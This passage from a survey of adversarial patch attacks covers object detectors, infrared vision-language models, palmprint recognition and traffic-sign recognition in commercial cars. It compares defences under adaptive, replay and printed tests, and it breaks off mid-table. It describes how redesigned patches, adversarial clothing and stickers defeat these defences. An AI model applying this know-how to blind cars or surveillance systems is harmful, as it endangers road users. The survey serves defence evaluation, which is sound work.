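The attack used the approximation above against watermarking. Against smoothing, it computed gradients through the multiplication in the formula. These were enough for the attack to work, even though the defence's thresholding step has no usable gradient.

The comparison is fair because it uses the same networks as the original papers and begins by roughly reproducing their results with the ordinary attack. The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, and a free choice of position could only have made the attack stronger.

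Naseer and colleagues had claimed that their defence withstood backward pass differentiable approximation. An adaptive test by a defence's own designers is useful evidence but not conclusive, because someone else may find a better attack. Certified defences avoid this problem for attacks within their certified bound.

### Redesigning an infrared patch

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, ran the same kind of comparison on vision-language models, which relate images to text, after adapting them to infrared images. They designed one patch, a mesh of curved lines, to work on many images of people. The patch was a square with sides a quarter of the person's height. The attack succeeded if the model, given 80 categories, classified the image as anything other than "person".

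| Model and patch | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Undefended model, original patch | 94.33% |
| After adversarial training, original patch | 15.33% |
| After adversarial training, redesigned patch | 78.00% |

On 300 images, the size of the main test set, these rates correspond to 283, 46 and 234 successes. Redesigning the patch restored nearly four-fifths of the successes that adversarial training had removed. Anyone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the training had largely solved the problem.

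The attacker was adaptive but not white-box. It could see the model's feature vectors for an image, but not the weights or gradients. It kept a population of 50 candidate patches and altered and recombined them over 100 generations, or about 5,000 trials. A white-box attacker could run the same search and also use gradients, so it could achieve at least 78 percent.

The result is weaker evidence about adversarial training in general. Standard adversarial training keeps generating new attacks against the model as its weights change. Hu and colleagues seem to have trained on randomly transformed copies of their finished design, and they adjusted only a small set of added weights. A model trained this way may mostly learn to ignore one pattern.

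They also tested Hayes's watermarking defence. It cut the original patch's success rate to 45.33 percent when it had to locate the patch, and to 24.67 percent when given the patch's location. They give no result for a patch redesigned against watermarking, so these figures can't be compared with the 78 percent. Their search needs no gradients, so the masking step that had to be approximated in 2020 would not have obstructed it.

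### Patches and clothes beyond the usual size

Tests on object detectors usually report average precision (AP), which combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are wrong. It runs from 0 to 100, and a high score under attack is good for the defender.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested enlarged patches against feature norm clipping (FNC), which caps the unusually large feature vectors that patches tend to produce inside a network. The same experiment compared attackers who knew about the defence with attackers who did not. With patches of the usual size, the undefended detector had an AP of 37.30, while the detector with FNC stayed above 53 even against patches designed with FNC in place.

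The experiment then enlarged the patch until its sides were 1.5 times as long and its area 2.25 times as large. Patches designed on the undefended detector still left the defended one with an AP above 60. With patches designed against FNC, AP fell quickly as the size increased, and at the largest size FNC gave no significant advantage over having no defence. Removing the protection took both a larger patch and knowledge of the defence, so testing only with patches designed on the undefended detector would have missed the failure at every size.

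At 1.5 times the usual side length, the patch covers 18 percent of a square box around a person and 30 percent of a box three times as tall as it is wide. Both figures far exceed a five percent bound on the object, and the result at this size doesn't contradict a claim about patches of the usual size.

Few people could carry a board that large without attracting attention, so the researchers moved on to clothes. They designed patterns for a shirt and trousers on a rendered 3D figure, then printed the patterns and sewed the clothes. Two actors wore each set and turned in front of a camera. The table compares FNC with a detector adversarially trained to resist small changes across the whole image.

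| Defence and measure | Designed on the undefended detector | Designed on this defended detector | Designed on all three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, digital AP | 62.65 | 5.97 | 11.08 |
| Adversarial training, printed attack success | 5.47% | 76.56% | 64.84% |
| FNC, digital AP | 7.59 | 0.91 | 3.71 |
| FNC, printed attack success | 95.31% | 99.22% | 98.44% |

Adversarial training appears to be a near-complete defence against adversarial clothes in the first column, but not in the second. However, designing a pattern against one defence can make it less effective against another. FNC had an AP of 22.30 against the pattern designed to beat adversarial training, compared with 7.59 against the pattern designed with no defence. The jointly designed pattern in the last column mostly avoids this trade-off.

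The study attacked only these two defences adaptively. The other seven had already failed in the digital test against the pattern designed on the undefended Faster R-CNN detector, with APs of at most 5.32, so a harder test could have added little. In the printed test, however, local gradient smoothing and an entropy-based defence called IDBD held the attack success rate of clothes printed with that pattern to 28.12 and 25.00 percent. The jointly designed clothes raised these figures to 82.81 and 69.53 percent, even though their design took neither defence into account.

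### The 2025 benchmark of detector defences

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares 11 defences, using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to produce 94 types of patch and 94,000 attacked images. Its main ranking uses patches designed with full access to each undefended detector, which the paper calls a white-box setting that measures worst-case performance. That is accurate for a detector without a defence, but once a defence is added, the patches are no longer the worst case because they were not designed against it. Testing the finished patches later on a new detector is a replay test.

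Averaged over all detectors, AP was 30.7 without a defence, 76.5 with NutNet, 76.1 with PAD and 75.9 with NAPGuard. Local gradient smoothing came fourth of the nine uncertified defences, at 71.6, five years after an adaptive attack had cut its accuracy on ImageNet to 14 percent or less. The benchmark used a modified version that fills in the suspicious region instead of smoothing it, so the two results are not for exactly the same defence. Still, a high rank in this benchmark doesn't show that a defence would survive an attacker who knew about it.

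In a separate adaptive experiment in the benchmark, many of the defences lost much of their protection. SAC, which uses a trained network to find and remove patches, was easy to bypass, but PAD held up well. However, the attacks varied in strength, according to the benchmark's supplement. For five defences, including SAC and NutNet, the benchmark repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers. For NAPGuard and another patch detector, it added the defence's output to the attacker's loss. The attack on PAD could not follow gradients, because the way PAD uses a large segmentation model blocks them. It instead used patches designed to blend in with their surroundings so that PAD might overlook them.

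PAD's good result could mean that no effective patch exists or that this substitute goal was poor. The benchmark attributes PAD's robustness partly to the difficulty of optimising through its segmentation model, which is a reason to distrust the result. A search without gradients would be a better test, but PAD takes about 30 seconds per image. On one machine, trying 5,000 candidate patches would take more than 40 hours with one image per patch and nearly six months with 100. This slowness hinders testers more than attackers, who may have more machines or time.

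An easy way to check the attack search is to enlarge the patch until it covers the whole person. A successful hiding attack must exist at that size, since the attacker could paste in a picture of the empty background. If the search still finds no successful attack, the search is flawed.

There is a better argument for Jedi, which uses entropy to detect patches, and Zmask, which looks for unusually strong activity inside the network. Patches seem to need the properties these defences detect, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch. Other researchers can test this claim by looking for effective patches that lack them. Chou and colleagues made a similar argument for SentiNet.

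The ranking can also mislead in comparisons with certified defences. With one patch on the YOLOv3 detector, PAD scored 86.6 and the certified defence ObjectSeeker scored 69.2. Both results come from the same attack, which was designed without either defence in mind, and only ObjectSeeker also offers proofs of robustness.

The same problem affects the comparison with PatchCleanser in *Concept-Based Masking*. It used patches that had already fooled the undefended network, so it did not measure how well either defence resists an adaptive attack. PatchCleanser scored slightly lower, but a proof backs part of its score.

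### Defences with adaptive tests as their main result

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, report adaptive tests for their own defence and for all the defences they compare it with. PBCAT is a form of adversarial training for detectors. It places a patch at random inside each object's box, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds a faint perturbation to the whole image. PBCAT has no separate filter, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through the whole system.

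The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN. The two kinds of clothing cover far more of the person than the patch does.

| Defence | Patch | Tiled clothing pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training on small whole-image changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Jedi still gives useful protection against the patch but almost none against the clothes, so its argument about necessary properties may depend on the size of the pattern. PBCAT holds up much better, and it scores slightly lower than the undefended detector on unattacked photographs (95.4 against 96.2).

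Training on patches alone was not enough to produce the gain. When Li and colleagues used only ordinary square patches, AP was 35.4 against the patch and below 2 against both kinds of clothing, no better overall than with no defence. Adding the whole-image changes raised AP against the patch to 72.8, and selecting squares by gradient accounted for the rest of the gain. PBCAT scores 60.2 against the tiled pattern in the main comparison but 63.3 in the tables on design choices, a discrepancy too small to affect the conclusion.

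Results varied between detectors. On DN-DETR, PBCAT scored 56.8 against camouflage clothing but only 16.8 against the tiled pattern. PBCAT also reports a test of the Faster R-CNN version on four videos supplied by the designers of the two clothing attacks. This was a replay test, because nobody had made those clothes to defeat PBCAT.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combine adversarial training with a filter. The filter uses a wavelet transform to measure how strongly brightness varies at fine, medium and coarse scales, and blurs any region where the variation exceeds a threshold. The adversarially trained detector then processes the filtered image.

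They designed three adaptive attacks. The first follows gradients through the filter and the detector. Those gradients pass through the blurring but don't show how to avoid triggering it, so the second attack adds a penalty for strong variation. The third keeps every patch pixel between 0.415 and 0.585 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the patch has too little contrast to exceed the threshold. The table gives AP against a patch on the body.

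| Adaptive attack | Filter alone | Filter with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the whole system | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Penalty for strong variation | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Restricted contrast | 58.78 | 92.71 |

The low-contrast attack is the strongest against the filter alone and the weakest against the combination. This supports combining the filter with the detector, since a patch faint enough to escape the filter is close to the small changes that the detector has learned to resist. It also shows why one adaptive attack isn't enough, because with only the gradient attack, the filter alone would have appeared 13 points better than it was.

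A stronger attack might lie between these three. Zhang and colleagues used a single weight for the penalty, so the obvious next step is to try a range of weights or a patch with slightly more contrast. The combined defence scored 70.08 against the tiled clothing pattern and 54.64 against the camouflage, compared with PBCAT's 60.2 and 56.4. The two papers' attacks seem about equally strong, because both papers report nearly the same scores for plain adversarial training. But the filter makes gradients harder to use than PBCAT does, so the combined defence's scores are more likely to fall under a new attack.

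In this study too, the videos of real clothes were a replay test. Zhang and colleagues describe that setting as non-adaptive.

### The case for testing old patches

Defenders can reply that most people who use a patch will have downloaded someone else's design and may know nothing about the defence. For an operator worried about downloaded patches, a replay test measures the relevant risk, and an adaptive test may overstate it.

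Preparing a defence for known patches can work well. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* retrained SAC on its patch collection, then tested it on a rectangular "invisibility cloak" patch left out of the training. AP rose from 4.17 to 71.29, a large practical improvement against a patch that anyone could already copy, even if a new attack might defeat the retrained model.

A replay test supports claims about how a defence performs against the patches in the collection and, more weakly, against similar ones. It can also show that a defence is bad, because an attacker with full knowledge could reuse any old patch that defeats it. It can't support a claim of robustness to white-box attackers.

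How much this matters depends on how many attackers use a patch made for the defence. If the share is $\pi$, the adversarially trained infrared model would misclassify

$$(1 - \pi) \times 15.33 + \pi \times 78.00$$

percent of attacked images. That is 21.6 percent if one attacker in ten has the redesigned patch, and 46.7 percent if half do.

The share may not stay low, because the redesigned infrared patch is as reusable as the original and a single search could supply many attackers. If a defence is widely used, attackers also have more reason to search for such a patch. A replay test therefore needs repeating as new patches appear, and its result should state the date and the patches used.

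## Simulated scenes and printed patches

A digital patch has exact pixel values, while a printed patch's appearance depends on the light, the viewpoint and the camera. Most of the tests so far pasted patches into images, so their success rates can be too high or too low for a printed patch. The size of the error depends strongly on how much the viewpoint and lighting vary.

### What printing and photography change

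A printer can reproduce only some of the colours in an image file, and ink only reflects the light around it. A digitally pasted patch, by contrast, keeps its full brightness even in deep shadow. In *ARMOR*, a study of car detection from above, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe such a patch as acting like a light source. In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) add that the lens and the camera's image processor distort a printed patch, as do changes in distance, angle and lighting.

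Distance mainly destroys fine detail. Suppose a patch is a chessboard of single black and white pixels, with values 0 and 1. From twice as far away, each camera pixel covers a block of two by two patch pixels and records their average, 0.5. The whole patch turns grey, whereas a pattern of broad blotches would survive. Motion blur and poor focus also average neighbouring colours.

Designers usually handle angle and lighting through expectation over transformation. They often add two penalties to the attack's objective to handle colour and fine detail. Bagley and colleagues trace both penalties to the 2016 work on printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition.

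The non-printability score addresses the loss of colour. Let $C$ be the set of colours that the printer can reproduce, which an attacker can estimate by printing a colour chart and photographing it. A common form of the score adds up each patch pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(p) = \sum_{i,j} \min_{c \in C} \lVert p_{i,j} - c \rVert.$$

The score is zero if the printer can reproduce every pixel. The score treats each pixel separately, so the black and white chessboard can score zero even though it looks grey from a distance.

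Total variation addresses the loss of fine detail by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Let $h_{i,j}$ be the difference between a pixel and its neighbour across, and $v_{i,j}$ the difference between it and its neighbour below. Bagley and colleagues use the form

$$\mathrm{TV}(p) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{h_{i,j}^2 + v_{i,j}^2}.$$

For a single row of pixels, total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 scores 1. A large area of one unprintable colour scores zero, so total variation can't replace the non-printability score.

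### Do the penalties weaken the patch?

The penalised patches were sometimes stronger on digital images, even though each penalty restricts the attacker and a perfect search without it should find a digital patch at least as strong. Bagley and colleagues measured the average precision of a person detector on digital images, where a lower score means a stronger attack. The detector scored 24.97 against an earlier patch design and 44.60 against the same design without the non-printability score.

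*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called AdvAD and tests it with and without a total variation penalty. Removing the penalty weakened the attack on the Faster R-CNN detector, whose mean average precision (the average over object classes) rose from 29.27 to 37.81. The scores of two other detectors changed by less than 1.5 points.

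The penalties may steer the search towards broad patterns that work on more images. Chance may also play a part, since two of Bagley and colleagues' own patches scored 22.23 and 16.28 despite differing only slightly in one setting.

*AdvScene* reports that changing the weight of either penalty made little difference to the viewpoints from which a patch worked. The experiment inserted the digital patch into a simulated scene without modelling the printer, so it shows that favouring printable colours hardly limits the attacker, but not how much it helps once the patch is printed. Measuring that would require two printed patches, one designed with the colour penalty and one without.

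### Patches on photographed road signs

Pasting a patch into images with random transformations takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it on the same images. It is a reasonable way to compare two patches under stated conditions. But the pasted patch may float in the sky, or directly face the camera even though the sign it is on is turned away.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, keep the test digital but make the patch follow the scene. Their benchmark contains 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, software finds the outline and uses its corners to work out how to tilt and stretch the patch. It then adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast to those of the sign:

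$$P' = aP + b.$$

Here $b$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and $a$ is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If these percentiles are 0.2 and 0.6, a patch that ran from black (0) to white (1) now runs only from 0.2 to 0.6 and keeps 40 percent of its contrast. Both adjustments are differentiable, so a white-box attacker can optimise the patch through them.

Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, covering 11 kinds of sign in four scenes. They compared the patch's corners and colours, but this check did not test whether the rendered and printed patches fooled a detector equally often.

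In the main comparison, the attacker had full access to the detector and designed one patch for each of 11 kinds of sign. An attack succeeded if the detector missed or mislabelled a sign that it had detected correctly without the patch. Hingun and colleagues also ran a simpler test, common in earlier work, in which they pasted a drawing of each sign onto photographs at random positions and rotated it by up to 15 degrees. The small patch was 10 inches square, and the large one was two pieces, each 10 by 20 inches.

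| Detector and patch | Drawn signs | Photographed signs | Drawn signs, adversarially trained detector | Photographed signs, adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, small | 73.1% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, large | 99.6% | 82.0% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, small | 88.6% | 38.9% | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| YOLOF, large | 100.0% | 86.1% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, small | 56.9% | 28.0% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
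| DINO, large | 96.4% | 83.5% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple test overstated the attack success rate in every comparison, by up to 61 percentage points, and poorly predicted which kinds of sign were most vulnerable. The lighting adjustment mattered most. Omitting it raised the success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 points on Faster R-CNN, more than simplifying the patch's tilt did.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than researchers had believed. This conclusion depends heavily on patch size, since the large patches still succeeded on more than 80 percent of signs when the detector had no defence. On a 36-inch stop sign, the small patch covers about 9 percent of the face and the large one about 37 percent. The paper's text gives the small patch's increase in the share of missed signs as 8 to 12 percentage points in this version of the benchmark,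 but its table shows increases of 23 to 32 points.

### One patch seen from many viewpoints

REAP consists of separate photographs of thousands of signs, so it can't be used to test what happens to one patch as a camera moves around it. *AdvScene* builds a three-dimensional model of one place from many photographs, using a method called Gaussian splatting that represents the scene as small coloured blobs. The attacker designs the patch on a single photograph. Software then attaches it to the object's surface in the model, where it stays fixed while the camera moves.

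The researchers checked the simulation with real prints on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took an average of about 305 photographs per scene and rendered the simulation from the same camera positions. They also tried ordinary pasting, with the flat patch reshaped for each viewpoint. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier returned the attacker's label.

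| Distance | Angle from straight on | Printed patch | *AdvScene* simulation | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| All views | All angles | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Overall, pasting overstated the printed patch's success by only 6 points, because an error of 60 points at close range and a steep angle was partly offset by errors in the opposite direction elsewhere. A tester who looked only at the bottom row would miss these larger errors.

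The bottom row also makes the simulation look more accurate than it is. *AdvScene* describes its result as 99.30 percent consistent with the printed trials, which means the two overall success rates differ by 0.70 points. At 3 metres or more, the simulated success rate was 15 to 17 points too high. Even equal success rates wouldn't show that the real and simulated patches fooled the classifier in the same images.

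The second and third rows are hard to reconcile because, at steep angles, the printed patch almost never worked from under 1 metre but worked two-thirds of the time from slightly farther away. Different objects may dominate the two groups of photographs, and seven scenes are too few to separate the effect of the object from that of the angle.

*AdvScene* then applied the method to 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 rendered views of each. Targeted attacks on classifiers worked best near the viewpoint of the original photograph and less well as the camera moved away. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed from far away and at steep angles.

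Patches designed without random transformations almost never worked from new viewpoints. Most of the improvement came from random changes of perspective, rotation, position and scale, while blur and noise alone added almost none. Hingun and colleagues also found that adding random colour changes or noise during design barely helped the attacker, though their design photographs already contained real variations in lighting.

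Viewpoints where a patch failed may still be vulnerable, because the attacker in *AdvScene* designs the patch from one photograph. A white-box attacker could photograph the site from many angles and optimise the patch inside the same kind of model. *AdvScene* deliberately excludes this attack. It also leaves out shadows, weather, motion blur and printing faults.

### Trials with real objects

A printed trial includes the real ink, light and camera, but each new condition takes time to test, so samples are usually small. Results are also hard to compare because people stand differently and the light changes between photographs.

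Bagley and colleagues replaced the printed sheet with a screen in front of a life-sized cardboard figure, so they could switch patches without moving anything. They used six figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting, at distances of 2 to 9 metres and at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. For each patch, they averaged the person detector's highest score over multiple frames.

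They used this set-up to test patches made of flat areas of colour, which should hold up better at a distance than fine detail. At each step of the design, an algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and gives each group its average colour, so the groups can change shape as the patch develops. On digital images, the two best-known settings left the detector with average precision scores of 22.23 and 16.28, compared with 24.97 for the earlier design. Grouping the pixels only after the design was finished gave 30.64, so the grouping has to happen during the design process.

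On the screen, the clustered patches lowered the detector's scores more than the earlier design did at most distances and angles. Every patch's effect tended to weaken with distance, though with large, unexplained jumps. Bagley and colleagues plot the scores but give no success rates, so the trial doesn't measure how much less effective the patches are in physical tests than in digital ones. A screen also emits light and has its own range of colours, so the trial can't show how much printing would weaken a patch.

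Two other results suggest that the loss was large in harder conditions. With real people, the patches failed in most of the positions and rotations tried. Bagley and colleagues say that the physical results on detectors other than the one used to design the patches were not good enough to report, although the same patches had transferred well to some of those detectors on digital images.

*CAAP* shows how a simulation can give the attacker abilities that a printed patch doesn't have. It attacks palmprint recognition, and its main results are digital, with physical trials to check feasibility. Under attack, seven recognition models misidentified an average of 91.60 to 98.48 percent of palms, depending on the dataset. One dataset consists of 1,040 smartphone photographs of 52 palms, taken from 25 to 30 centimetres away.

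In these tests, every palm gets the same patch pattern, but a small network sets the patch's position, rotation, size, brightness and contrast separately for each palm. A person can move or turn a printed patch but can't change its size or contrast for each new palm. The digital success rates therefore apply to an attacker with more freedom than someone holding a single print.

CAAP's most useful result for defence tests may be that a patch's shape matters as well as its area. On one of the public datasets, a square patch covering 4.4 percent of the palm image had an average success rate of 75 percent, while a cross of about the same area reached 92 percent. The cross has arms 40 pixels long, so a defence that covers patches with square masks would need masks at least 40 pixels wide, each covering nearly 10 percent of the image. A test that used only squares of the same area would not show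 the higher success rate or the need for larger masks.

In AdvAD, Zhu and colleagues give detailed results for their digital tests, but only example images for their tests in a driving simulator and with printed patches. In the digital tests, mean average precision, averaged over three detectors, was 28.32 with their patch and 50.48 with a plain white square. They say that the printed patches consistently achieved high success rates, but give neither the rates nor the number of images.

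They also ran two kinds of printed test. In one, they printed a whole picture that already contained the patch and photographed the print. This tests the printer and camera, but the patch and its surroundings share the same light and angle. In the other, they put printed patches in real indoor and outdoor scenes, which is much closer to an actual attack.

### A patch that lost nothing in printing

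Wang and colleagues found hardly any drop between pasted and printed patches in one case. Their detector finds cars in video from a fixed camera above a street, and the attacker sticks a patch to a car's roof. They had only 843 labelled images, so they developed a defence, also called ARMOR, that needs little data. During training, it blacks out everything except the cars, puts patches of random noise on the cars, and then adds ordinary images back in.

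The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is present. Detectors of this kind usually report a car when confidence is at least 0.50. The attacker designed the patch on the original detector, using total variation, the non-printability score and random transformations.

| Detector | No patch | Pasted patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Retrained on local images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
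| Retrained with ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Printing the patch made almost no difference to the two retrained detectors, and the original detector did even worse with the printed patch. This set-up suits the attacker because the roof always faces the camera and the distance changes little. Printing was also no obstacle for Chou and colleagues, whose printed patch fooled a classifier in all 541 frames of their video.

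The attack also worked under motion blur. Wang and colleagues filmed palm-sized model cars driven by pull-back motors, and printed patches cut the ordinary retrained detector's confidence from 0.95 to 0.23. ARMOR's confidence fell only from 0.65 to 0.59, but it started much lower because its training images contained no blur.

### How realism changes a defence's score

Only some patches within the area bound can be printed, so a digital test can make a defence look weaker than it would be against printed ones.

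In the REAP results, adversarial training helped Faster R-CNN much more on photographed signs, which have real lighting and viewpoints, than on drawn signs. With large patches, it lowered the attack's success from 82.0 to 53.6 percent on photographed signs, but only from 99.6 to 98.8 percent on drawn ones.

A defence developed only against smooth patches in printable colours may fail when an attacker uploads an image with saturated colours and single-pixel noise. A system that accepts uploaded images therefore needs to be tested with unrestricted patches, including those that would be unrealistic in a physical scene.

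Digital tests can also understate the threat. A digital attacker could use a smooth patch, but a search with no smoothness penalty will often produce a noisy one. A defence that removes fine noise would pass that test but might fail against a smooth printed patch.

Image-specific attacks are still needed when patches are rendered realistically. Against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, small patches succeeded 5.1 percent of the time when designed for a whole class of signs and 16.0 percent when designed for individual signs. On the full version of REAP, which has 100 kinds of sign, the adversarially trained DINO missed fewer signs with a small patch (1.8 percent) than without one (9.4 percent). Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to patches seen in training. If it has learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, it may also report a sign when a patch is stuck to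 a wall, which would be easy to test.

### Does printability change which defences work?

Wang and colleagues argue that physically realisable patches on an object are a different threat from arbitrary pixel changes, so different defences help. Their best evidence comes from SHIELD, a defence that uses JPEG compression to discard fine detail. SHIELD did well against patches of random noise, but against the smooth attack patch the detector did about as badly with SHIELD as without it.

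But the two patches differ in more than smoothness, because only one was optimised to fool the detector. Wang and colleagues didn't test a patch optimised without the printability and smoothness penalties, so their data can't show whether the penalties changed which defences worked. A direct test would optimise patches with and without the penalties and try both kinds on every defence.

In tests of ARMOR's separate parts, adding noise patches to the training images raised average confidence from 0.14 to 0.25 against a patch designed for the trained detector. Blacking out the background as well raised it to 0.59 but caused many false detections, which later training on ordinary images mostly removed. Neither step uses realistic patches, so the improvement may have little to do with printability.

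ARMOR's lead over the other defences is more convincing. It kept an average confidence of 0.62 against a patch designed for its own trained detector, while the others scored 0.14 to 0.30. The test was easier for those defences, because their patch was designed on the retrained detector before the defence was added. Designing the patch with the defence in place could only have widened the gap. But when Wang and colleagues started the search against ARMOR from a random pattern instead of the earlier patch, ARMOR's confidence fell to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold.

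The printed trials used only the patch designed on the original detector, and compared ARMOR with that detector and ordinary retraining. They didn't include SHIELD or any other competing defence, so they provide no evidence about how the defences rank against printed patches. They also didn't test ARMOR against a printed patch designed to defeat it.

### Patches that outgrow the bound

A patch also fills more of the frame as the camera gets closer. In Bagley and colleagues' trials, moving the camera from 9 to 2 metres makes the patch's share of the frame about 20 times larger. If a patch covers 1 percent of the frame at 9 metres, a certificate for patches up to 5 percent would stop applying when the camera is closer than about 4 metres.

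Nearer views may also be more dangerous. In the *AdvScene* trials, the printed patch seen nearly straight on succeeded 63 percent of the time from under 1 metre and 25 percent from 3 metres or more. Testing a defence only on patches that cover at most five percent of the frame could leave out the distances at which the attack works best.

Systems that crop the image to an object, as the palmprint systems do, avoid much of this problem. For systems that use the whole frame, a defender could state the bound in physical units, as REAP does for patches, and add a minimum distance. A tester can use a tape measure to check a bound such as "stickers up to 20 centimetres wide, seen from at least 2 metres away".

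## Commercial products, public weights and the realism of full knowledge

Carmakers rarely publish the weights of the networks that read road signs, so an attacker trying to fool one with a sticker usually lacks them. In almost all tests so far, the attacker has had the weights of the target network. Whether this makes a test unrealistic depends on whether it is meant to measure today's risk or to support a claim about a defence.

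### The argument over secrecy

In *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023), Chen, Li and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less practical against targets such as Google Cloud Vision or self-driving cars, because most real applications don't release their models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of stickers on traffic signs, makes the same point.

An attacker without the weights can design a patch on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, or can send images to the target model and use its outputs to guide the attack. Chen and Li's attack, DevoPatch, needs only the predicted label. It starts with a picture that the target already classifies as the wanted label, cuts out a rectangle and pastes it into the image under attack. The search adjusts only the four integers that set the rectangle's corners, and looks for the smallest rectangle that still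 works. The resulting patch is specific to that image. An attacker could run this search against an online service, but not easily against a passing car, because the attacker can't see the outputs of the car's model.

The reply to the objection is that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. Cryptographers follow a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. Weights can leak, and a car that runs its own vision model carries a copy of them. A white-box attacker can also use any patch that a black-box attacker finds, so a defence that withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with partial knowledge.

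The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a key is easy to replace, while a vision model has no small secret part that its owner can change after a leak. Good ciphers also stay secure when the attacker knows how they work, whereas many patch defences fail once the attacker knows about them. An operator choosing between two imperfect defences may reasonably care more about the attackers it is likely to face. But a designer who claims robustness to white-box attackers can't use secrecy to excuse a defence that fails against them. Finding out how often real attackers have the weights would require records of actual attacks.

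### Stickers tested on four cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs, designed without access to the model, consistently fooled a commercial car system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), using four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Of the cars, labelled C1 to C4, C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

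The researchers tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. No code was available, so they rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked on the research models about as well as the original papers reported, or better. For each attack, they designed one sticker pattern on YOLOv5 and another on Faster R-CNN. They then drove each car past the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun, testing every combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

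| Attack | Published transfer to other research models | C2, stop sign | Other four pairings of car and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 3 with the Faster R-CNN pattern, 0 of 3 with the other | 0 of 24 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 3 with the YOLOv5 pattern, 0 of 3 with the other | 0 of 24 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, a rate of 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The published transfer rates also didn't predict which attack would do best, since the attack with the highest rate failed on every car.

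The 6.67 percent is an average over patterns, but an attacker needs only one that works. Two of the six patterns hid the stop sign from C2 every time, so anyone able to try all six on that car would have succeeded. Three failed runs also don't show that a pattern is ineffective, since one that worked 60 percent of the time would still fail three runs in a row about 6 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gives the car many chances to detect the sign, so a few more runs would probably not change the results.

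They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands.

### Why hiding a sign is hard

Wang and colleagues found that three of the cars, C2, C3 and C4, have a feature they call spatial memorisation, which may explain part of the gap. Once one of these cars has detected a sign, it stores the sign and its location until it has passed that location. In the tests, the researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. All three cars behaved as if the sign were still there.

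A sticker must therefore hide the sign for the whole approach. Divide the approach into $m$ periods, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and let $f_j$ be the chance that the sticker hides the sign during period $j$. If the periods are independent, the chance of hiding the sign from the system is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j.$$

For a fake sign the effect is reversed, because one detection is enough. If $g_j$ is the chance that the car detects the fake in period $j$, the attack succeeds with probability

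$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - g_j).$$

With five periods and a 50 percent chance in each, hiding succeeds 3 percent of the time and faking 97 percent.

Wang and colleagues used this model to rescore the three hiding attacks with white-box access to the research detectors each originally targeted. They averaged the scores over driving speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and different memorisation times.

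| Attack | Average share of frames hidden | Estimated success against a car that memorises | Share hidden at the worst distance |
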